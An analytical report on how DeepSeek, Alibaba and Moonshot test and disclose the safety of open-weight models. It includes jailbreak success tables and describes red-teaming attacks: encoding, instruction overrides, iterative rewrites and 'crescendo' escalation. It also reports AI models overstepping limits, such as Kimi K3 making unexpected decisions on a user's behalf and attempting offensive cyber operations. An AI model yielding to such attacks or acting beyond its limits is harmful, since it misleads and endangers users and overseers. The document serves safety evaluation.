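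DeepSeek then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label every response. A response counted as "safe" if the model engaged with the question, acknowledged the ethical risk and warned the user. A bare refusal from the model or a filter counted as "rejected". DeepSeek ranks rejections between safe and unsafe responses, because a user learns more from a warning than from a refusal. The company compared a sample of GPT-4o's labels with human judgments and found more than 95% agreement.

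For a second round, DeepSeek collected 2,232 jailbreak templates and attached them at random to the same questions. The results below are percentages of all responses.

| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Rejected, plain questions | Unsafe, with jailbreaks | Rejected, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| V3 alone | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
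| V3 with risk control | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 13.8 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |

On plain questions, R1 with its filter did about as well as o1. This compares the two services fairly, since DeepSeek says its figures for other companies' models include any filters those companies run. Someone who downloads R1 gets the model without the filter (first row), which responded unsafely to a quarter of the plain questions and six in seven of the jailbroken ones.

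For that person, V3 without its filter is the most useful comparison. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 from the same base model, so the difference between them comes from post-training. R1 is much better at mathematics and programming but less safe, by a modest margin on plain questions and a very large one under jailbreaks. R1 was the only model in the test that refused less often when DeepSeek added a jailbreak.

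DeepSeek offers two explanations for its jailbreak results. It says reasoning models rely more heavily on outside filters, and open models face worse problems because people run them locally without any. The second explanation can't account for R1's 85.9%, because V3 had no filter either and its figure was 36.4%. The first describes the pattern but doesn't explain why jailbreaks overcame R1's own safety training so easily. The test included only two reasoning models, and one of them, o1, is available only through OpenAI's service, so it is also hard to tell whether the problem is common to reasoning models or specific to R1.

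DeepSeek's summary is sometimes more favourable to R1 than its figures are. The company concludes that R1 handles questions about illegal behaviour "exceptionally well". With the filter, R1 gave unsafe responses to 6.6% of those questions and rejected 39.1%. Without the filter, 28.9% of its responses were unsafe, the highest figure for any model in that group.

### What the filter does to the answers

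The risk control system can only remove responses, so it should turn unsafe responses into refusals, and the figures fit this. On plain questions, the unsafe share fell by 16.7 percentage points and the rejected share rose by 21.7. The safe share dropped from 69.2% to 64.2%, probably because the filter also retracted some responses that GPT-4o would have accepted. Under jailbreaks, the safe share fell from 12.2% to 8.4%, and nearly all of the protection came from refusing 87.3% of the requests.

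Refusing a jailbroken request for help with a crime is a good outcome, and o1 refused almost as often. Refusals would be a problem for people whose harmless questions happen to contain a listed word. The 1,120 questions all concern risky subjects, so they can't show how often harmless questions are refused for that reason.

DeepSeek's test in other languages gives more credit for refusals. The company translated its questions into 50 languages, using only a sample for the less common ones, for a total of 9,330 questions. A safe response earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe response none, so the model gained four points each time the filter replaced an unsafe response with a refusal. R1's average score rose from 74.2% to 85.9% with the filter, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 88.3%. Without the filter, R1 scored about the same as GPT-4o, and it had no languages below 60%, the level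 at which DeepSeek calls a language high-risk, while GPT-4o had two. R1's weaknesses don't seem to be concentrated in a few neglected languages.

The filter also raises R1's scores on public safety tests. DeepSeek reports that R1 averaged 95.0% across six of these tests, compared with 93.6% for o1 and 95.3% for Qwen2.5. It took four of the six scores from HELM, an independent testing platform, and ran the other two tests itself. DeepSeek gives separate R1 scores with and without the filter only for HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. R1 scored 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without it, while Qwen2.5 scored 83.0%.

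DeepSeek attributes R1's low HarmBench score to requests for copyrighted material. For example, R1 would write out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" when asked, which counts as unsafe on the test. The 35.0% score would be less alarming if most of the failures were song lyrics, but DeepSeek doesn't break it down by type of request. The score also rose to 58.0% when DeepSeek hid the chain of thought from the judge, so in many cases R1 wrote something unsafe while reasoning but left it out of the final answer. The harmlessness reward had covered the reasoning too, so that part of the training seems to have worked poorly.

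### What DeepSeek left out of the safety report

DeepSeek reports content-safety tests but no dangerous-capability tests, so its safety report has no evidence on how much R1 could help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. Better public evidence on biology came from OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with a later version of R1.

DeepSeek also didn't simulate malicious fine-tuning, which may be the larger gap for an open-weight model. For R1, though, fine-tuning might remove few safeguards that a jailbreak doesn't already bypass, since the model resisted so few jailbroken requests. The safety tables have no results for R1-Zero or the six distilled models, all of which skipped the harmlessness stage.

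*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?*, an AI governance researcher's critique of the paper, calls the safety evaluation very thorough but objects that it is all "static testing", whereas real attackers keep looking for new methods. The criticism is fair, because DeepSeek attached templates at random from a fixed set, while a determined person would read R1's response and try again. For R1 alone, the 85.9% result could not get much worse. The objection matters more for the 4.3% result with the filter, since an attacker who worked out which words triggered the review could try to avoid them.

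The same researcher complains that DeepSeek never discusses who is responsible when the model produces something harmful. DeepSeek does acknowledge that open release could lead to misuse, and it responds by advising developers who deploy R1 to add a filter.

Despite these gaps, DeepSeek disclosed far more in the *Nature* supplement than Microsoft did about Phi-4-reasoning. It published the instructions it gave the filter, distinguished the model's safety from that of the system around it, and reported a jailbreak figure that reflects very poorly on its own model. A business choosing between R1 and Qwen2.5 in late 2025 could have used these numbers.

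### What DeepSeek published with V4

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes, Pro and Flash. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as R1. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro scores 90.1% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, up from R1's 71.5%, and has a Codeforces rating of 3206, up from 2029. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), estimates that V4-Pro trails the best closed models in reasoning by three to six months. V4-Pro can also work as an agent, using software tools over many steps. R1's safety tests didn't cover this kind of use.

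The separate model card (DeepSeek, 2026) is eight pages long, and its headings seem to follow European documentation rules. It describes the model's architecture, three reasoning modes, licence, intended uses and training data, and how to get the model (through the API or by downloading the weights). It includes no safety tests, description of safety training or mention of a filter. Under "Acceptable Use Policy", the card refers API customers to DeepSeek's terms of service. For people who download the weights, it gives only the MIT licence, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what they use the model for.

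The part of the card most closely related to safety covers privacy and law. DeepSeek says it excludes credit card numbers and other identifying information from its training data, filters out personal information that web pages happen to contain, and tests the data before using it. It also says that if it builds training examples from what users type, it first removes anything that could identify them. These steps protect the people in the data but have little bearing on whether V4 will help someone hurt others.

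The technical report is mostly about engineering, and no heading in its table of contents mentions safety. The section on pretraining data describes a filter to remove mass-produced, machine-written web text, which could make the model worse. The section doesn't mention a filter for hazardous material, such as the biology filter OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

DeepSeek also changed the part of post-training that had included R1's safety reward. For V4, it trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them. For tasks without a checkable answer, it replaced the kind of reward model used for R1, which returned a single score, with V4 itself, which evaluates responses against written criteria.

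This method could easily be used for safety, by training one of the specialists to handle harmful requests or by including criteria that penalise dangerous answers. The team doesn't say whether it did either in its description of post-training. The R1 preprint at least disclosed that there was a harmlessness reward and which part of the response it covered.

DeepSeek's main comparison of V4-Pro with rival models also has no safety tests. Its 22 rows cover knowledge, reasoning, long documents and agent tasks. One row is Chinese SimpleQA, the quiz on which R1 had lost points because of its safety training. V4-Pro scored higher, at 84.4%, and DeepSeek doesn't mention refusals when discussing the results. The higher score isn't evidence of lighter safety training, because V4-Pro is much larger than R1. DeepSeek also ran its own tests of practical work, which cover Chinese writing, search, office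 tasks and coding.

### Did the habit last?

Outside scrutiny seems to have led DeepSeek to expand a few sentences on R1's safety into a report. DeepSeek had to satisfy *Nature*'s reviewers to get the paper published, and it probably wanted the scientific standing that a preprint could not give it. By then it also had an in-house test set, an automated judge and a collection of jailbreaks, so testing the next model would have taken much less work. If the preprint had lacked a safety section because of an oversight or a lack of tools, one would expect V4's model card to include similar tables, but it has none.

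DeepSeek most likely publishes safety results only when someone whose approval it wants insists on them. But this inference is based on one developer and two releases, and other explanations are possible. DeepSeek may still run the tests without publishing the results. It calls the V4 models a preview, so it may be saving some material for a final version. It also took almost eight months to publish R1's safety results, so V4's launch documents may not include everything it will eventually disclose.

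DeepSeek also publishes information outside V4's launch documents. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, cites a separate DeepSeek page on its models and algorithms, along with the *Nature* supplement. The launch documents therefore show only what DeepSeek chose to present on the day people could first download the weights. That day, a business deciding whether to build on V4 could look up its scores on 22 capability benchmarks, but the model card gave no jailbreak rate, and the figures in *Nature* were for a model more than a year older.

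## What do the Qwen and Kimi reports say about safety?

Alibaba's Qwen team published its report on the Qwen3 models in May 2025, four months after DeepSeek released R1. Moonshot published its report on Kimi K2 in July. Alibaba's researchers mention safety as a label on training data, but they used no safety tests to compare the finished models with rivals. Moonshot's researchers describe their safety training in a few paragraphs and give safety-test pass rates for K2 and three competing models, including Qwen3, whose own report gives no such scores.

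### A safety label on Qwen3's training data

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes eight models with between 0.6 billion and 235 billion parameters, all released under a permissive licence. Users can choose whether each model reasons at length or answers straight away. The Qwen team pretrained the models on about 36 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. It also built a system that labelled more than 30 trillion of these tokens by educational value, field, domain and safety.

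The team used the labels to filter the text and decide how much of each kind to include. It may have used the safety label to remove weapons instructions, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, or only to remove pornography and abuse. Yang and colleagues don't define the label or say how much text they removed with it. They chose the mixture by training small models on different versions of it, but they don't say whether they considered safety in those experiments.

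### Which rewards could have taught Qwen3 to refuse

The two flagship models, with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters, went through four stages of post-training. In the first, the team fine-tuned them on worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code, logic and science. An older Qwen reasoning model wrote most of the solutions, and the team removed any that were wrong, repetitive or obviously guessed. In the second, the team used reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, which raised the larger model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 70.1% to 85.1%. There is no obvious place for safety in either stage, because every problem has a right answer and each stage trains the models to reach it.

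The third stage taught the models to answer with or without reasoning. The examples without reasoning covered coding, mathematics, translation, creative writing, question answering and role-play, among other tasks. Refusal examples would fit easily among these, but Yang and colleagues don't list any.

In the last stage, the team used reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. It wanted the models to follow instructions, keep to a format, give people answers they like, use tools and handle specialised jobs such as answering from a set of documents. It used three sources of reward:

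- a program that checks the answer or its format against a rule
- an older Qwen model that compares the response with a reference answer
- a reward model, trained on human preferences, that scores the response without a reference

The reference answers and the human preferences could both serve as safety training without being labeled that way. The model is rewarded for refusing to help with a crime if the reference answer is a refusal. And if the people who supplied the preferences marked down harmful answers, the reward model would have learned to give such answers lower scores, as DeepSeek's did for R1.

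The Qwen team describes its reward model as a way to make Qwen3 more engaging and helpful. Someone who judges answers only on those qualities may prefer a clear answer to a harmful question over a polite refusal, in which case the reward would weaken the model's safety. The outcome depends on the instructions the team gave its judges, which the Qwen3 Technical Report doesn't describe.

The other six models skipped most of this. They learned by imitating the flagships, and this imitation took about a tenth of the computing the four stages would have needed. It would be useful to know whether the flagships' refusals carried over.

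### What the Qwen team measured instead

Yang and colleagues compared the largest Qwen3 model with other reasoning models on 23 benchmarks. They grouped five of these under "alignment", which in AI safety usually refers to whether a model's goals match what people intend. The five benchmarks measure whether the model follows instructions exactly, writes well and gives answers that a judge prefers. None of them measures whether it refuses harmful requests.

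The team also tested the 32-billion-parameter model on 13 benchmarks after each of the last three stages. The team had written four of these itself, including one that checks whether creative writing is the right length and another that checks whether the model turns its reasoning on and off when told to. The team could presumably have written a test for harmful requests too, so a lack of tools is a poor explanation for the gap.

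The same comparison shows that the last two stages lowered this model's score by 2.4 points on AIME 2024 and 2.7 points on a coding benchmark. The researchers suspect that training on a wider range of tasks weakened its specialist skills, and they accepted the loss to get a more versatile model. If safety examples were part of that wider training, nobody outside Alibaba can tell how much of the loss they caused.

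### Does publishing a filter make up for this?

Alibaba did publish safety work on a separate product. In September 2025 it released Qwen3Guard, a family of open-weight filter models built on Qwen3. They label a user's request or a model's answer as safe, unsafe or controversial, and a business can decide whether to let controversial text through. One version reads the finished text, while another checks an answer as the model writes it and can stop a bad answer partway. The filters have 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run alongside a business's main model.

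A company that builds a chatbot on Qwen3 can download a finished filter. This is more practical help than DeepSeek gave R1's users, who had to build their own from published instructions.

A report on Qwen3Guard doesn't replace a safety report on Qwen3 itself. Qwen3Guard is a separate filter that anyone running Qwen3 can leave out, and its scores measure how well it classifies text, not how Qwen3 behaves without it. DeepSeek's jailbreak tests of R1 showed that a model can be much less safe without its filter.

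The Qwen team could use its filter, Qwen3Guard, to improve its safety reporting. It could run harmful requests through Qwen3, count how many answers Qwen3Guard labels unsafe, and publish the count for each model size. It could also use the filter's labels as a reward when training the next model.

### How Moonshot trained Kimi K2 to resist jailbreaks

*Kimi K2 Technical Report* (Bai, Bao et al., 2025) covers both safety training and safety tests for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters that Moonshot designed to work as an agent. K2 isn't strictly a reasoning model, because it doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers, but Moonshot later built reasoning models from it.

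The Qwen and Kimi reports say little about hazardous material in the pretraining data. Bai and colleagues checked the text for correctness and quality, and they refer readers to the report on an earlier model for most of the processing. They don't describe a filter like the one OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

K2's reinforcement learning tasks include safety, alongside mathematics and software engineering. Moonshot's staff wrote a set of harmful requests by hand, covering common risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. One model repeatedly rewrote these requests to get an unsafe answer from a second model, for example by presenting them as role-play, fiction or academic discussion. A third model judged whether each attempt had worked, using criteria written for the task.

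This method produces training material that resembles real jailbreaks, which a list of blunt questions wouldn't. But Bai and colleagues don't say how many requests they used, how much the training changed K2's behaviour, or what they did with the judge's verdicts. The description comes in a section on rewards, so K2 probably earned a reward when it withstood an attack.

In a second part of its training, K2 compared its own answers to open-ended requests in pairs and ranked them against written criteria. Bai and colleagues say this should improve safety, along with helpfulness, creativity, depth of reasoning and factual accuracy. None of the criteria they print is about safety. Three require clear, engaging and objective answers, and two forbid K2 from opening with praise or explaining why its answer is good. Moonshot's staff wrote more criteria for particular situations, some of which may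 deal with harm.

Bai and colleagues admit that the printed criteria may make K2 sound more certain than it should, because they discourage disclaimers such as "this may not be accurate". That could matter to someone who asks it about a medicine or a contract.

### Moonshot's red-teaming results

Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. Moonshot used Promptfoo, an open tool that writes hostile prompts and analyses the responses, and had people review the results. The tests fall into five categories:

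- **harmful content**, such as hate speech, harassment and self-harm
- **crime**, including drugs, cybercrime, child exploitation, copyright violations, and chemical and biological weapons
- **misinformation**, which also covers invented facts, specialist advice and political opinions
- **privacy**, mostly attempts to extract personal information
- **security**, such as requests for malicious code or for the model's hidden instructions

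Moonshot sent each kind of request plainly and then with four attack methods. The first encoded the text to hide the words, and the second added instructions meant to override the model's own. In the third, an iterative jailbreak, the tool rewrote a failed request and tried again. In the fourth, a "crescendo", it started a harmless conversation and led it step by step towards the harmful request. The table shows what percentage of the responses to criminal requests passed.

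| Criminal requests | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100.0 | 99.6 | 95.5 | 99.2 |
| Encoded | 97.0 | 89.4 | 84.9 | 98.5 |
| Overriding instructions | 75.8 | 91.7 | 69.7 | 98.5 |
| Iterative jailbreak | 57.6 | 21.2 | 25.8 | 53.0 |
| Crescendo | 56.1 | 31.8 | 42.4 | 59.1 |

All four models handled plain requests well. Under the two persistent attacks, K2 and Qwen3 failed more than 40% of the time, and the DeepSeek models more than 50%.

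Bai and colleagues single out one result that favours K2. Under iterative jailbreaks for harmful content, it passed 92.2% of the tests, while its rivals passed between 66.7% and 74.5%. They don't comment on its security result under the same attack, though Moonshot's table includes it. K2 passed 43.9% of those tests, level with R1 and far behind Qwen3's 78.0%. The table also shows that K2 was the weakest of the four at protecting privacy under this attack.

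Across all 25 combinations of category and attack, Qwen3 passed an average of 89% of the tests, K2 84%, and the two DeepSeek models about 81% each. Alibaba, which developed Qwen3, published no such test itself. But Qwen3 refuses too reliably for this to be an accident, so Alibaba probably did safety training that it didn't describe. Some of the refusals may also have come from older Qwen models, which generated a lot of Qwen3's training text. We therefore can't conclude from the Qwen3 report that nobody had worked on the model's safety.

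When DeepSeek tested its models without filters, V3 resisted jailbreaks much better than R1, but in Moonshot's test V3 did slightly worse than R1 on criminal requests under both persistent attacks. Moonshot used an updated V3, which may explain some of the difference. The attacks also differed in that DeepSeek attached fixed templates to its questions, while Moonshot's tool could try something else after a refusal. V3's better score in DeepSeek's test may therefore overstate how well it would resist an attacker who keeps trying.

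### How much weight the pass rates can bear

Moonshot used very few prompts. It planned three for each combination of topic and attack type, or six where the tool worked in both English and Chinese. The crime category has 11 topics, so it has at most 66 prompts per attack. K2's lead over Qwen3 under iterative jailbreaks is three prompts. The large differences, such as K2's lead over the DeepSeek models on the same test, are probably real, but the small ones aren't a reliable basis for ranking the models.

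The categories are also broad. The Crime category includes both copyright violations and chemical and biological weapons. Moonshot gives only a combined score, so a reader can't tell whether K2's failures mostly involved copyright or weapons. A separate weapons score would not have been very informative, though, because there were at most six weapons prompts per attack.

A model can pass a safety test without detecting the danger. Bai and colleagues note that some prompts lost their meaning after several rounds of rewriting, so the responses to them meant little. The near-perfect scores on encoded requests may have a similar cause, since a model that fails to decode a request would also pass. Moonshot instead reads these scores as a sign that encoding hardly affects the models' robustness.

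Moonshot doesn't say whether Qwen3's reasoning was on during these safety tests. It turned reasoning off for the capability benchmarks, to match K2. If it did the same here, the scores measure Qwen3's safety only without reasoning, and its safety might be different when it writes out a long chain of thought.

The strangest limit of K2's safety section is that it treats the model as one that only produces text, although Bai and colleagues built K2 to be an agent. They trained it with more than 20,000 simulated tools and over 3,000 real ones, and they report its tool-use scores at length. Yet they explain that some of the safety tests involve misuse of APIs and outside tools, and that these suit agents better than plain language models. An agent can delete files or send messages, so its mistakes can do more damage than a bad answer.

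All of these are content-safety tests. The safety section includes no dangerous-capability test and no simulation of malicious fine-tuning, so OpenAI's comparison of K2 with gpt-oss gives a better idea of the worst case. Moonshot also released the weights of K2's base model, which had no safety training, but safety-tested only the finished version.

Moonshot still published more safety information on K2 than Microsoft did on Phi-4-reasoning or DeepSeek did in its first R1 report. No journal reviewers had asked for it, which counts against the idea that Chinese developers report on safety only under outside pressure. Moonshot also compared K2 with its closest rivals and included the results where K2 did worse.

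### What Moonshot published when it launched K3

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes K2.5, which extended Moonshot's K2 to images. In July 2026 Moonshot announced K3, which always reasons before it answers. K3 scores 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 75.1% for K2, and Moonshot reports that K3 designed a simple chip in a single 48-hour run without human help.

Moonshot opened K3 to users and API customers on 16 July and published the weights ten days later. In its launch post, Moonshot says it used the wait to settle technical details with the companies that would host K3 and the people who maintain the software for running it (Kimi, 2026). The post doesn't mention a safety review. Z.ai, by contrast, used such an interval with GLM-5.3 to let security partners examine the model.

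The Kimi K3 report has no safety section either. The closest it comes is a warning about "excessive proactiveness" in its list of limitations. Because Moonshot trained K3 on long, difficult tasks, the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when it runs into a small problem or an unclear instruction. Moonshot advises anyone who needs an agent to stay within limits to write those limits into the system prompt.

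This admission is useful, and it concerns the kind of agent behaviour that the K2 tests left out. But Moonshot doesn't report how often K3 oversteps or how effectively written limits restrain it. OpenAI found that gpt-oss often let users override the system message, so developers can't assume a written limit will work.

The model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, compares K3 with rival models on 45 benchmarks covering reasoning, coding, office work, law, finance and vision. None is a safety test, and the card doesn't describe any safety training or risks. Government testers in Britain and the United States later found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

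The card mentions refusals in one footnote, about a coding benchmark that Moonshot wrote itself. Some of the benchmark's 80 tasks involve cybersecurity or safety, and Moonshot discloses how often safeguards interfered with its American rivals' models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one and had 13 "fallbacks", apparently cases where the service switched to a less capable model. Disclosing this is fair to the rivals, since a refused task presumably counts as a failure and makes a model look worse at coding than it is. The card on Hugging Face gives no such count for K3, so it has more information on how often other companies' models decline risky work than on whether K3 ever does.

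Moonshot left the details of K3's training to a technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), which came out with the weights. The report has 47 pages on architecture, data, training, serving and evaluation, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. K2's red-teaming results were also in a technical report, so K3's launch post and model card aren't directly comparable with K2's report, but they show what Moonshot considered worth telling most users on the day they could start using K3.

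### Did reporting keep up with capability?

Moonshot's K3 is far more capable than K2, but the documents that most users will read contain no more safety reporting than K2's did. K3's model card lists 45 capability scores and no jailbreak results. DeepSeek's launch documents for V4, published three months earlier, also lacked jailbreak results. Both companies had already published jailbreak tests of an older model, so both knew how to run them.

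Alibaba's Qwen3 report included no safety results, so a later report had none to drop. The company put its public safety effort into a filter. It has since released newer models, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on model design, treats Qwen3.8-Max as a frontier release alongside K3. Qwen3's figures are too old to describe Qwen3.8-Max.

Neither company explains its choices in these documents. Yang and colleagues end with plans for better data, more efficient designs, longer inputs and more reinforcement learning for agents, and safety isn't among them. Kimi's launch post presents K3's overreach as a side effect of training for long tasks, which at least suggests that Moonshot gave those tasks priority.

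Cost alone is a weak explanation for the missing safety results on K3's model card. Moonshot's K2 tests needed a free tool, a few prompts per topic and some hours of human review, which cost very little compared with training a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. A worst-case study like OpenAI's would have cost much more, but Moonshot could have repeated the K2 tests on K3 and put the table on the model card.

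## Does a short safety section mean a less safe model?

Alibaba published no safety results for Qwen3, yet Qwen3 resisted Moonshot's attacks better than Kimi K2 or either DeepSeek model did. That result could be a fluke, but there is broader evidence. Several research groups have counted what developers report about safety across many models, and governments and independent testers have examined some of the same models directly. Their results suggest that the length of a safety section reflects a company's habits fairly well but poorly predicts how its model behaves under attack.

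### Which model cards mention safety?

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, checked whether popular models, which more people depend on, come with better safety information. They searched the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 for safety-related words, using a list of AI risks from NIST, the US standards agency. They also recorded whether each model had a licence and an acceptable use policy, which sets out what people may not do with the model.

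Almost all the models (498) had a card, and 376 had some field about safety. Only 106 had an acceptable use policy. Safety words most often concerned information security (288 models), followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (256) and harmful bias (183).

A model's popularity, measured by downloads, explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related words its card contained. The developer's identity mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to have many safety words and Qwen's cards few, while cards for DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss were spread across the range. In a computer comparison of the cards' full text, cards from the same company also tended to cluster together.

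The makeup of the sample probably explains part of this. Qwen models made up 96 of the 500, and a company that releases dozens of models is likely to reuse a template, so those 96 cards may reflect only one or two decisions about what a card should contain. Every model in the sample is also fairly popular, so the study can't show whether obscure models have worse documentation. Still, if user demand drove safety reporting, the reporting should differ between the most popular model and the 500th, and it hardly does.

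Counting words is a crude way to measure safety reporting. A developer can raise its count by warning that a model "may generate harmful content", even if it has tested nothing. Chae and colleagues found many such general warnings, often with no description of the tests, the failures or the kinds of attack that make the model less safe. The method also misses anything a company publishes outside the documents being counted. The researchers left out Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen because the model cards don't refer to it. A word count would also miss OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, which is a separate paper.

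### Which safeguards do developers report for open weights?

Casper and colleagues looked only at safeguards that still matter once anyone can download and alter the model. They took the ten organisations with the most downloads among those that released foundation models in 2025, and chose the most-downloaded model family from each. They then searched the documentation for five things:

- filtering or selecting training data for safety
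- training the model to resist tampering
- testing what the model does after someone has tampered with it
- releasing the model in stages
- marking or tracing the model so that others can identify altered copies

For each one, they recorded whether the developer wrote nothing, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a whole section or paper. Developers wrote nothing for 43 of the 50 combinations of model and safeguard. Six developers mentioned safety in their choice of training data, and OpenAI reported tampering tests for gpt-oss. None of the ten mentioned any of the other three safeguards.

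OpenAI has two entries, a paragraph on data and a paper on tampering. Microsoft has a paragraph on data for Phi-4, the older model it built Phi-4-reasoning from. Alibaba has one to three sentences on data for Qwen3, and DeepSeek has nothing for R1. Moonshot was not among the ten.

R1's row is blank, despite the eleven pages on safety in the *Nature* supplement, because those pages are mostly about DeepSeek's filter and how R1 answered harmful questions. Casper and colleagues deliberately left out ordinary refusal training and outside filters, since neither is specific to open-weight models. A developer can write a lot about safety without covering what happens when someone alters the weights.

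The researchers say they didn't intend the table as a scorecard, and that "no mention" doesn't mean a developer skipped the work. They offer three possible explanations for the blanks: developers don't use these safeguards, they use them without documenting them, or good methods don't exist yet. The lack of good methods could well explain why nobody reports tamper-resistant training, since outside attackers have defeated every version so far. It explains the lack of staged releases less well. Some forms of staging need new technology, but developers don't need it to give outside testers a few weeks with a model before publishing the weights, as Z.ai later did with GLM-5.3.

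### How do the transparency and safety indexes rank the five?

Two regular indexes grade whole companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to their whistleblower policies. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores.

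Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave DeepSeek 32 points out of 100 and Alibaba 26, against an average of 41. OpenAI's score fell 14 points from the year before, and it was in the same middle group as DeepSeek and Alibaba. That group averaged 36. Microsoft declined to take part, and the researchers didn't score Moonshot.

These totals make OpenAI and DeepSeek look more alike than they are, because OpenAI is fairly open about how it tests its models and DeepSeek about how it builds them. Wan and colleagues asked five questions about risks, such as whether the company tested for them before release and published the results on release, and five about mitigations, the steps a company takes to reduce those risks. OpenAI did far better than DeepSeek on both sets. On four questions about the model itself, including its size and architecture, DeepSeek and Alibaba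 each got three points and OpenAI got none. The risk and mitigation scores are therefore a better guide to safety reporting than the total.

OpenAI's score is for o3, a closed model, because Wan and colleagues assessed each company's flagship. The score reflects OpenAI's general practice and doesn't measure how well the company documented gpt-oss.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had a panel of independent experts grade nine companies in six areas for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The scale runs from A (4.0) to F (0). In July 2026 OpenAI received a C, while DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Alibaba did not fail. The institute did not grade Microsoft or Moonshot.

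| Developer | Open-weight safeguards reported, of 5 (Casper and colleagues) | Risk questions met, of 5 (Wan and colleagues) | Mitigation questions met, of 5 (Wan and colleagues) | Grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 (gpt-oss) | 3 (o3) | 4 (o3) | C |
| Microsoft | 1 (Phi-4) | declined | declined | not graded |
| DeepSeek | 0 (R1) | 1 (R1) | 1 (R1) | F |
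| Alibaba | 1 (Qwen3) | 0 (Qwen3) | 0 (Qwen3) | above F |
| Moonshot | not covered | not scored | not scored | not graded |

OpenAI ranks first in every column, but the order of the others varies. DeepSeek scores higher than Alibaba on transparency but lower in the Future of Life Institute's grades, which also cover areas such as governance and safety frameworks. Moonshot makes one of the most capable open-weight models, Kimi, but appears in none of the columns, so the only evidence on Kimi comes from the company's own reporting and outside testing.

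The researchers also disagree about what counts as disclosure. Casper and colleagues credit Alibaba with a brief mention of safety in its data work, presumably the sentence in the Qwen3 report about labelling training text for safety. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* quotes that sentence but gives no point for data processing, because Alibaba doesn't describe its methods. Both judgments are reasonable, since Casper and colleagues were checking whether a developer had mentioned the subject at all, while the Stanford scorers were checking whether a reader could learn anything from the mention.

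The disagreement can be much larger than this. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used language models to search the web for documentation on 50 AI models and vote on whether each topic was detailed, mentioned or absent. Nearly half of the marks were for safety tests and critical risks. Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI scored highest, at around 80%. But xAI had tied for last place in the Stanford index, with 14 points, and it later got an F from the Future of Life Institute. Some of the gap may come from newer models with better documentation, and some from the weights each group gave to different topics. A language model may also give credit for a paragraph that a human expert would find inadequate. The whole evaluation cost less than $3, so it can't have involved much close reading. Microsoft's high mark is a company average and doesn't make up for the single page on Phi-4-reasoning.

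These studies agree that developers report much more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong. Wan and colleagues found that, at release, 12 of the 13 companies had published results on capabilities but only four had published results on risks. In a separate sample of 100 model cards, Mamirov and colleagues found that over 90% included technical details such as the architecture, while about 65% covered safety evaluations, often only in passing.

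IBM is the main exception. It scored 95 in the Stanford index with an open-weight model and got every point for risks. Releasing weights doesn't seem to prevent a company from reporting on safety. Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences mostly depend on how much priority each company gives to transparency, which fits what Chae and colleagues found in the model cards.

None of these studies tested how a model behaves, which is necessary to judge whether it is safe. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) likewise notes that the Future of Life Institute's grades don't certify that any particular model is safe to use.

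### What did two governments find in Kimi K3?

Moonshot launched K3 in July 2026 with no jailbreak results or dangerous-capability tests in its launch post or model card. Within a week, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested it for hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results.

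The first test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model starts with a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. It might first crash the program, then read and change its memory, then control what it does next. The last stage is making the program run any code the attacker likes. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for hacking a month earlier. K3 never reached the last stage, while the best models reached it on about 20 tasks.

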